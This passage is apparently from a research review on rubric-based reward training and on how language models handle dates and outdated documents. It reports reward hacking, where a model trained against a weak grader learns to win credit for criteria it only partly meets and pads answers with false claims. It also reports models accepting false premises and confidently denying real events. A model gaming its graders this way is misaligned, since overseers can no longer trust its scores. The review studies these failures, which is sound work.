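Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall has a weight of 0.9.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies a slightly shortened rubric to two invented answers. The brief answer recommends 150 units and explains why. The detailed answer works through the formula, notes that the condition is severe and needs care, and recommends all 780 units with no warning about the dose.

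| Criterion | Weight | Brief answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the condition is severe and needs care | 0.3 | No | Yes |
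| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | **5.3 in total** | **2.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.49** | **2.0 ÷ 5.3 = 0.38** |

The brief answer scores slightly higher. However, a careless grader might give the detailed answer credit on the fourth criterion for its calculation, without noticing that it omits the reduced dose. The detailed answer would then score 2.7 ÷ 5.3, or 0.51, and training would favour the dangerous recommendation.

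Gunjal and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each question and trained it by comparing each answer with the group. This limits what the model can learn about buried facts. If none of the 16 reports on a company mentions its lawsuit, they all lose the same credit, so the criterion for mentioning the lawsuit has no effect on training. The developer would first have to get the model to mention such lawsuits occasionally, perhaps by showing it good example reports.

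They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for undesirable content, and that an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn. If the good criteria are worth 10, 6 and 4 points, an answer that meets the first and third but also triggers a criterion worth −8 scores (10 + 4 − 8) ÷ 20, or 0.3. An empty answer scores zero, but under the training rubric above it would get 0.9 ÷ 5.3, or 0.17, for avoiding the pitfall.

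In one comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Grader rates each answer against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |
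| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly beat plain ratings. Their advantage over ratings that use a reference answer is smaller, and it disappears when the rubric's author had no reference answer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference answer.

The three rubric results come from a version in which the grader gives a single rating based on the whole rubric, which worked better overall than adding up the weights. The model scored 38.8% without the labels for essential, important and optional criteria and 37.2% with them, a gap that could easily be noise. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. These results give no evidence that the weights taught the model to prioritise, but they don't prove that weights are useless for materiality, because HealthBench rewards broad coverage.

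Training on the separate science questions also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to training with plain ratings, which is evidence that some of the improvement carries over to a new format. But the medical training questions averaged only 45 words, so a model could improve on them without learning to pick out the important facts in a long patient record.

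### When models learn the wrong lesson

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both the training and the HealthBench tests of *Rubrics as Rewards*, so a model could score higher by exploiting that grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper also from Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this happens. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regrade the answers. When the model newly gained credit for a criterion, they counted that credit as wrong if all three judges rejected it.

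When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers, the share of credit given wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, as in the bicarbonate example. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

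One warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising after an independent grader's scores have levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign that doesn't require an independent grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its input, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubrics' criteria. In every run, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the independent scores peaked, so developers can use it to decide when to stop training.

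A better grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. After training on medical questions with the stronger grader, the three judges preferred the trained model's answers 86% of the time when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers 78% of the time when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while conciseness fell by 2.9, relevance by 1.1 and factual correctness by 0.9. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

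The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with different weights, so this remains a correlation. But the incentive is easy to see. If mentioning the parking dispute costs nothing and might match a criterion, a model should always mention it. Now suppose a material fact earns one point and an immaterial one costs *c* points. Including a fact with probability *p* of being material pays off when

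*p > c ÷ (1 + c).*

With *c* at 0.05, the model should include anything with more than about a 5% chance of being material. The penalty for clutter therefore sets the materiality threshold the model learns, and the developer can choose the penalty by weighing the effort of checking an item against the harm of missing a material one.

Researchers have tried several other remedies, mostly outside law, medicine and finance. *V-Rubrics* (2026) trains models on questions about images, and a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else in an answer. Under this rule the detailed bicarbonate answer would score zero, but so would a good answer if the grader wrongly found a pitfall in it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can check from those that need a model's judgement. For a report on Harrow Lane, a program could check that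 the limit is given as 7,000 tonnes, and a model could judge whether the report explains why the limit matters.

Preference training can also teach a model to substitute length for quality. *SelfCite* used pairs of better and worse citations, in which the better ones were slightly longer, and a model trained on the unmodified pairs learned to cite more. Its average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and its score on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues countered this by adding random nearby sentences to the worse citation until both were about equally long, and the score rose to 71.5. Even with this balancing, training on 8,000 pairs instead of 2,000 raised the average length to 195 tokens and lowered the score to 64.4.

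Penalising length is a blunter remedy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers grew without limit when the researchers removed the length penalty. With the basic training method alone, answers shrank to almost nothing. A length penalty can help keep a model from burying the lawsuit in a long report, but the model may then omit it, so the penalty is safe only alongside a reward for including material facts.

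Some graders prefer short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which are models trained to score answers, on school mathematics problems. One based on Qwen 8B picked the correct answer 85% of the time when it was concise, but only 71% when it was verbose. DeBERTa, an older model, did better with verbose answers, picking the correct one 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise. Correcting for length raised the Qwen model's accuracy on verbose answers from 71% to 81% with almost no loss on concise ones, but it lowered DeBERTa's from 84% to 47% without improving its accuracy on concise ones. A developer therefore has to measure a grader's bias before correcting it. The judges who preferred the original model's shorter medical answers may also have been biased toward short answers, although they found more factual errors in the longer ones.

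Training can also make a model's judgement depend on where evidence appears in the input. Liu and Liu compared the base version of Qwen3.5 9B with the post-trained version. In inputs of 8,000 tokens or more, bad news made the post-trained version 3 to 5 points less likely to recommend selling when unrelated text came before the company's filing, but 1 to 2 points more likely when that text came afterwards. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this reversal, which did not occur in the base version. Shuffling the documents in each training file would make position useless as a clue, without extra labelling.

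Alarming wording is another plausible shortcut, since material facts often appear near words like "breach" and "default". A model that relied on such words would flag the neighbour's angry letters about parking and miss the Harrow Lane amendment, a calmly worded notice. A developer could test for this by writing calm and alarming versions of each fact, with identical figures, and checking whether the model treats them alike. Training on both versions with the same label should also reduce this reliance.

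A more demanding test would keep the documents the same and change the decision, for instance from running Harrow Lane's plant to closing it for the land. A model that has learned to judge materiality should then list different facts, while one that relies on length, position or wording will list the same ones. None of these training experiments ran this test, so it is still unclear whether a model trained on one decision can judge what matters for another.

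## Why models misjudge the current date

Whether a document still applies depends on today's date, and a model can't learn that date from its training. Its weights stay the same after training ends, while people go on using it for months or years. Suppose the buyer's lawyers ask a model whose training data ends in April 2026 for Harrow Lane's current tonnage limit, and don't mention that it is now 1 December. The model can fail in three ways:

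- It may not know recent facts. If the lawyers forget to attach the file, the model might recall the 2022 permit from a trade magazine and answer 12,000 tonnes.
- It may have the wrong date. If it reads the amendment but assumes that it is still April, it will treat the drop to 7,000 tonnes as a future event and again answer 12,000.
- It may reject a true report because the report is newer than its training data. It could dismiss the board minutes of May 2026 as fictional and leave out the lawsuit.

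A model can get missing facts from an attached file or a web search, and the date from a sentence in the prompt. These don't help much if the model treats every claim about events after its training as false.

Missing facts are the easiest failure to measure. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of fact-checking, GPT-4o correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024 but only 49% of claims that postdate its training. The two sets contain different claims, so part of the gap may exist because the later claims are harder.

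In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked models about news published on 17 and 18 November 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, often appeared to search the web and then chose the option "not enough information". In 31 of the 79 cases where it did this, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. The model was treating a real date as unreal because it was later than expected. It may not have rejected any evidence, though, because the search results may never have reached the step that produced the final answer.

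### Why a stated cutoff is unreliable

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn against relying on a model's stated knowledge cutoff to guard against missing facts. Developers publish a cutoff to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing later. The date may cover only the main stage of training, while examples that people wrote or rated afterwards contain newer information. Some developers don't publish a cutoff.

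Paleka and colleagues give the example of a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Presidents Biden and Xi met in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, 15 November. The example shows that a model's denial can depend on the cutoff stated in its instructions. It doesn't prove that the model had later training data, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

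Researchers have therefore tried to measure cutoffs from the outside. An early method, from *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024), checks how well a model predicts the text of documents from different dates. According to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025), it showed that a model's effective cutoff can differ from the stated one, because recent copies of the web contain a lot of old text and developers fail to remove all the duplicates. The method needs the model's word probabilities, so it works only on open models.

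LLMLagBench needs only the tested model's answers. The language model DeepSeek-V3 extracted about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. Pęzik and colleagues checked these by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke. One question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 also scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searches for dates at which the average score drops abruptly.

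| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured drops | Questions refused after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Its stated cutoff matches the second drop, but its knowledge of the preceding two years was already patchy. That knowledge may be better than the average indicates, because the model refused nearly half the questions from those two years and might have answered some of them correctly. GPT-OSS-120B's pattern is more dangerous because it kept answering most questions about events it had little knowledge of.

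Asking a model for its training cutoff is less reliable than looking it up. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. September 2021 was the cutoff of some much older OpenAI models, so GPT-OSS-120B may be repeating information about them from its training data.

A model's knowledge cutoff also varies by subject. Meta's stated cutoff for Llama 3.3 70B is December 2023, and LLMLagBench's estimate is about October 2023. But Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found that the model's knowledge of monthly economic figures, share prices and interest rate decisions ended in mid-2021, ten quarters before the stated date. GPT-5's knowledge of the same facts ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. Llama's gap probably exists because thousands of pages repeat a major news story, while few mention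 the price of oil in a particular month.

Qian and colleagues also tested whether models can identify which facts they have learned. They used 2,226 dated facts but left out of the accuracy score any that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 picked the right value 76% of the time, compared with 27% by chance, but chose the option "I know this value" for only 38% of the facts. When it chose "I do not know", it was still right 61% of the time. For example, it answered that it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51.

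Telling GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before each event cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The date in the prompt changed how the model described its answers but not the information it used to produce them.

### Two measures of the current year

A Stanford study found a similar split in how models represent the date itself. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the year in two ways. The first infers it from grammar. The model receives the words "In 1960 there", and the researchers record how probable it considers different verbs as the next word. They repeat this for every year in a range. The tense-based year is the first year *y* for which

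*P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there").*

If a model gives the past tense a higher probability than the other verbs for 2022 (0.55 versus 0.38) but a lower one for 2023 (0.40 versus 0.53), its tense-based year is 2023. The second measure, the stated year, is the average of the model's answers to ten different prompts that ask for the current year, such as a request for a story that starts with that year.

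In 13 models that had completed only the main stage of training, the tense-based year was on average 10 months from the end of the training data, while the method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.7 years. The comparison is a little unfair to *Dated Data*, because a model trained mostly on old copies of Wikipedia does have older knowledge of Wikipedia's contents, whatever the date of its newest training document.

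The tense-based year comes from patterns in ordinary text. OLMo 2, whose training data is public, trains on a large web collection and then on a smaller, selected one. Between these stages, its tense-based year moved from 2021 or 2022 to 2023 or 2024, depending on the model's size. Counting which tenses accompany which years in the two collections showed a similar shift.

Models settle on a particular year later, during fine-tuning on example requests and answers. Before this step, OLMo 2 1B, which has a billion weights, gave years that averaged 2011 and varied by 15 years between prompts. Afterwards it gave 2023 every time. When the fine-tuning examples contained no years, its answers were also consistent, but the year was 2021. The examples therefore teach the model both to answer the question and which year to give.

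The two years also seem to arise in different parts of the model. In the 7B version, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the tense is controlled by a single direction in the model's internal numbers at the position of the year in the sentence. When they replaced the value along that direction with the value for another year, the verb changed to match. They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year, and the parts of the model that affected it varied with the wording of the question.

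They then tried to move both years to a new target:

- **Prompting.** They added the sentence "The current year is" and a target year to the model's instructions, for each of 351 years from 1900 to 2250. In a 1B model fine-tuned with such instructions, the stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases and the tense-based year in 1.7%. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The tense-based year never left the range from 2019 to 2030.
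- **Fine-tuning on shifted years.** They made eight versions of the model by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years throughout the fine-tuning examples. The stated year came within a year of the target in all eight, but the tense-based year reached the target in only one.
- **Editing the weights directly.** Edits aimed at the stated year hit all eight targets, and edits aimed at the tense-based year came within six years of all eight. Each kind of edit left the other year almost unchanged.

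The one-in-eight result may understate how well fine-tuning works in practice. Most of the targets were decades or centuries away, while a developer updating a model needs to move it by only a year or two. The version aimed at 2029 reached it exactly, and the one aimed at 2041 missed by one year. But reaching the target year didn't mean the model had learned a clear boundary between past and future. The researchers also scored how well the tenses fitted the target across all years, with 0 as a perfect score. The version that reached 2029 scored 0.81, which is worse than the roughly 0.69 a model would score by giving past and future equal odds in every year, assuming natural logarithms.

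The 1.7% figure comes from one small model. Prompting changed the tense-based year more often in some other models, and how often it did so had no simple relation to model size.

| Model | Stated year matched | Tense-based year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
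| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

A model can apply the Harrow Lane amendment by comparing 1 July 2026 with 1 December 2026 when both dates are in its input, whatever verb it would put after "In 2026 there". So none of this shows that models misread dated documents. But the study suggests a risk when nothing prompts the model to compare the dates explicitly. It might write that the limit "will fall" in July 2026 even though the prompt gives a December date, and a hurried buyer could conclude that the plant still has time at the old limit. A simple test would be to give the model the file with several different dates in the prompt and check whether the tense in its report changes when it should.

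In January 2026, some chatbots got the next year wrong. Landymore (2026) reports in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied that 2027 was next year, gave the correct date of 15 January 2026, and then corrected itself. ChatGPT 5.2 also made this error and corrected it. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, gave the current year as 2026 and next year as 2028. Gemini 3 answered correctly. A habit learned from older text could explain why a model answers wrongly at first and correctly after writing out the date, but nobody has tested this explanation, and each example is a single conversation.

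### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Within hours, *Wired* magazine asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also rejected the premise and suggested that such reports probably came from misinformation.

According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), *Wired* attributed the wrong answers to the knowledge cutoff and called them "expected behavior". The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a cutoff of September 2024, so its training data couldn't contain the raid.

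The Tow Center, the journalism research centre at Columbia University that wrote the CJR article, disagreed. On 5 January it put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed ChatGPT for deciding inconsistently when to search. Because searching costs money and slows the answer down, chatbots use unpublished automatic rules to choose which questions need it. Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and used less computing power on it.

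The retest is good evidence that the cutoff alone didn't cause the error, since the product could answer correctly despite it. It is weaker evidence about what happened on the first day, because the Tow Center describes only one repeated question, there was much more news to find by 5 January, and OpenAI may have changed its search rules in the meantime. The two explanations are compatible, since the cutoff explains why the model didn't already have the fact and the missing search explains why it didn't find it.

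Neither explains why ChatGPT was so certain. A model with data up to September 2024 had no basis for denying an event in January 2026, and could have answered that it didn't know. The denial makes sense only if the model treated an event's absence from its training data as evidence that the event never happened. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) described a similar case three days after the raid. Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the prize, and it persisted in a false claim about recent history.

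### When models search

Explicit references to time make a search more likely. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the questions about recent news and only 1% of the general knowledge questions. But 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent". The two models searched for 98% and 99% of the news questions with such a cue, and for 82% and 77% of those without one. Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions. It often answered that it lacked the information without using the tool that could have provided it.

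These figures are preliminary. Each model answered each question once, and because of a programming error, GPT-5 mini never received the instruction that discouraged the others from searching. The results for Claude and Gemini are unusable because the researchers couldn't reliably detect their searches.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) includes tests from August 2026 with 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. GPT-5 mini searched in 87.5% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 91.0%, GPT-5 in 92.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 93.9%. The questions used the present tense or words like "currently", so the rates may be lower for questions that only imply a need for recent information. Kale didn't test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which may search more reliably.

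Every answer given without a search was wrong. GPT-5 answered 23 questions this way, which accounted for just over a quarter of its errors. Most of its other errors came from poorly worded searches or from outdated and unreliable sources. When a separate program always ran a Google search and gave GPT-5 a summary of the top two results, its accuracy rose from 71% to 91%. Answering those 23 questions correctly would have raised accuracy by only 8 percentage points, so better searches matter at least as much as more frequent ones.

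How often a model should search depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can stop searching early in casual conversation but should search exhaustively for legal research. In Kale's test, a search cost one cent, so there is no reason to let the model decide whether to search when the purchase is worth $40 million.

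### Questions about the same day's news

Chatbots that do search can be very accurate about events from the same day. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them from 9 to 22 February 2026, about a month after the Maduro case. The test used 150 multiple-choice questions a day, 2,100 in total, produced from new BBC articles in six languages.

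| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Turning off web search lowered accuracy on the North American questions by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%, so the models could infer a fair number of answers from older knowledge. On one day's questions, removing the answer options lowered average accuracy from 87% to about 71%, which is probably closer to what users experience.

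The study's questions told chatbots the date, with openings such as "Today is February 10, 2026", so it doesn't test whether they know it. These openings also strongly encouraged them to search. The results therefore show what chatbots can do when they know the date and look for evidence, which is quite different from how they respond to a casual question about a sudden event.

The chatbots' main difficulty was finding the right source. In 39% of the 1,497 errors, the chatbot found nothing useful, and in another 33% it relied on a source about the same topic that gave different details. The researchers attributed only 1.8% of errors to confusion about time, but they think this is an undercount because some of the mismatched sources also involved the wrong date. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions,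 they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

Suzgun and colleagues also put false details into questions about real events. For example, one question attributed another organisation's figure to the Heritage Foundation. Grok 4 answered 70% of such questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 19% correctly. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, compared with 20% for Gemini 3 Pro.

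ChatGPT made the opposite error about Maduro when it rejected a true premise. Training a model to trust its users more would reduce such denials but make the model easier to mislead with false details, and training it to be more sceptical would have the reverse effect. Checking a reliable source helps with both problems. But a web search is unlikely to find a two-page amendment to Harrow Lane's permit, so the model has to work out from the file which limit applies.

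## Deciding whether a dated document still applies

A careful reader of the Harrow Lane file would work out the tonnage limit in four steps:

1. Find the date each statement took effect. The limit of 12,000 tonnes began on 14 March 2022.
2. Find any end date or replacement. The permit runs until March 2032, but the amendment ends the old limit on 30 June 2026.
3. Compare these dates with the date of the question. On 1 December 2026, the old limit has already ended.
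4. Decide how far to rely on the text. The reader should ignore the permit's figure for current production but still follow its other rules.

Finding the end date is the hard part, because a document is written before its replacement. The regulator issued the permit almost four years before the amendment, so the permit contains no sign of the change. Somebody who had only the permit could do everything else correctly and still answer 12,000.

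### When an outdated document overturns a right answer

Ahmed and colleagues tested what a model does when it knows the current answer and then reads an outdated document. They collected 317 real reversals from dated official sources: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. One such reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to stop deferring to federal agencies, which ended a 40-year-old doctrine. Each item has a question, the current answer, the answer that used to be right, and a document supporting each answer. Each document is only one line long and gives a year and a recommendation.

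The main measure is the poisoning rate:

*poisoning rate = questions that the outdated document turns from right to wrong ÷ questions the model answers correctly without it.*

Questions that the model gets wrong anyway don't count, so the rate isolates the harm done by the document.

When the outdated document had a neutral heading such as "Retrieved documentation from 2015", Llama 3.1 8B changed 30% of its correct medical answers to wrong ones (16 of 53), and Qwen2.5 7B changed 37% (19 of 51). These rates rose to 66% and 75% when the researchers told the models to follow the documentation if it conflicted with what they already knew. Each model got 19 more answers wrong and corrected none of its earlier errors. Without that instruction, calling the document "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but had little effect on Llama's.

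A model that follows a document when told to is obeying its user, so the higher rates partly measure obedience. The neutral rates are better evidence of misjudgement. Still, developers of RAG systems often want the model to prefer the documents to its memory, and they are usually right. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the up-to-date document with the same instruction, none of six open models lost a correct answer, and each corrected at least 97% of its errors. Training a model to distrust all documents would therefore lose most of the benefit of providing them.

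The next table gives the poisoning rates with the instruction to follow the document.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer, and in medicine they did worse. Without documents, GPT-5.5 correctly answered at least 92% of the questions in every field, but outdated documents overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues don't specify whether they told GPT-5.5 to follow the document, so its results may not be comparable with the 30% and 37%.

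A model that labels a document as outdated may still answer incorrectly when told to follow it. In a separate prompt, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but when told to follow the same recommendations, it got 35 of 53 questions wrong. Its labels were also a poor guide to which recommendations were outdated, because it labelled 39 of the 87 current ones as superseded too. Qwen2.5 7B labelled 76 of the outdated recommendations "uncertain" and only one superseded.

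### The same text at two dates

A high poisoning rate could mean that a model misjudges dates or simply that it trusts whatever it reads. To separate these, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. They gave the models the same old text twice, changing only the date of the question, so that the text was valid the first time and superseded the second. The models chose between the old answer and the new one. The measure is

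*applicability gap = share of old answers while the text is valid − share of old answers after it has been superseded.*

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always follows the text or always ignores it scores 0. In two more versions, the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
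|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of 50 cases. When the prompt gave the end date, the model switched in all 50. Llama 3.1 70B went from 7 switches to 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table.

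Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can apply a validity rule but don't reliably infer it from ordinary dates. Part of the explanation may simply be that the dates of a guideline and a question don't show when the guideline ended, since advice from 2015 may still hold in 2024. A model given only these dates has to remember from its training that the guideline was reversed. The explicit version states the end date, so the model only has to compare two dates. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that large models can make this comparison, but weaker evidence that they neglect information they have. The small models often failed even when given the end date.

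The researchers also looked inside the two large models by taking the internal numbers at the position of the question's date from the prompt where the text was valid and copying them into the one where it was superseded. This moved Llama's preference towards the old answer by 7.8 on a log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by about 2,500, and Qwen's by 23.1. The same swap around the document's own date had almost no effect. The size of the effect isn't surprising, because the swaps were in the first layer, where they are nearly the same as typing in the other date. More informatively, some of the components that carry the date's influence also help with ordinary date comparisons and numerical thresholds, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare quantities. This analysis covers at most 20 items per model, chosen because the answer changed with the date as it should.

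The study has other limits. A one-line recommendation gives a model much less to reason about than a real guideline, which may explain its scope or mention a planned review. The two-date experiment covers only two families of models from 2024. An automatic judge graded the free-text answers in the poisoning tests. It agreed with human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200 answers, but on only 84% of the sampled answers about platform policy.

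### When the replacement is also in the file

If missing information explains much of the date-only result, models should do better when they can see the newer document. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as numbered documents. A public index records which documents replace others and which only update them. The researchers took 48 replacements and asked four models to check answers that cited a standard as the right one on a given date. The models saw the title, date and abstract of both the older and the newer document, minus any sentence in the abstracts that revealed the replacement.

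Three kinds of answer cited an older standard. In the first, a newer standard had replaced it by the date of the question. In the second, the standard was replaced only after that date, so the citation was correct. In the third, a newer document had updated part of the standard without replacing it, so the citation was also correct. The table shows how many of 48 answers of each kind the models rejected because of the standard's date or status.

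| Model | Replaced | Not yet replaced | Updated but still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0 | 6 |

GPT-5.5 rejected almost every replaced standard and never rejected one that hadn't yet been replaced, for an applicability gap of about 0.96. The comparison with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 is loose, because GPT-5.5 is newer and its task was different. But the result fits the idea that a model judges validity much better when it can see what came next.

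The last column matters for Harrow Lane because the amendment updates the permit without replacing it. Every valid standard that the models wrongly rejected had nearly the same title as the newer document. The models seem to treat an older document as replaced when a newer one resembles it. This is often reasonable for standards, but it could lead a model to discard the permit's rules on noise and waste. Some of the models' rejections are defensible, since a few of the updates introduced a new version of the same protocol.

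Shah and colleagues then added a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the models caught at least 47 of the 48 replaced standards. When the researchers deleted half the links, so that the record listed 24 replaced standards as "in force", the models did far worse on those 24 than with no record.

| Model | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
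|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The models approved most of the missed answers without comment. The statement "No replacement recorded" was true, but it did nearly as much harm as the false one. In a buyer's file, the seller's index might list the 2022 permit as valid until 2032, and a model that trusts the index could stop looking for amendments. When given a warning, three of the models again caught most of what they had missed, but they also went back to wrongly rejecting updated standards. They appear to have returned to ignoring the record instead of weighing it against the texts.

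Regulations are harder to judge than these standards because officials change them piece by piece. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents from 1969 to 2025, which mix Bangla with English and mostly give dates in two calendars. Even when given the right documents, GPT-5.2, the best of nine models, averaged only 68.5% across eight kinds of task. It scored 87% when the answer was in one named document and 75% when it had to work out which of several amendments applied on a given date. When the question gave the date indirectly, such as "three years later", GPT-5.2 scored 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68%. An answer with the right duty rate but the wrong effective date got no credit.

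In the hardest task, a confident introduction stated the wrong version of a rule. No model scored above 28%, although the correct documents were in the same prompt. Sobhani and colleagues attribute this to models trusting the false introduction. Other mistakes also lower the score, so it doesn't show how often the models repeated the false version. Even so, a lawyer who opens a request with "Given the plant's 12,000-tonne limit" may make a correct answer less likely.

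### Conflicts with memory and between documents

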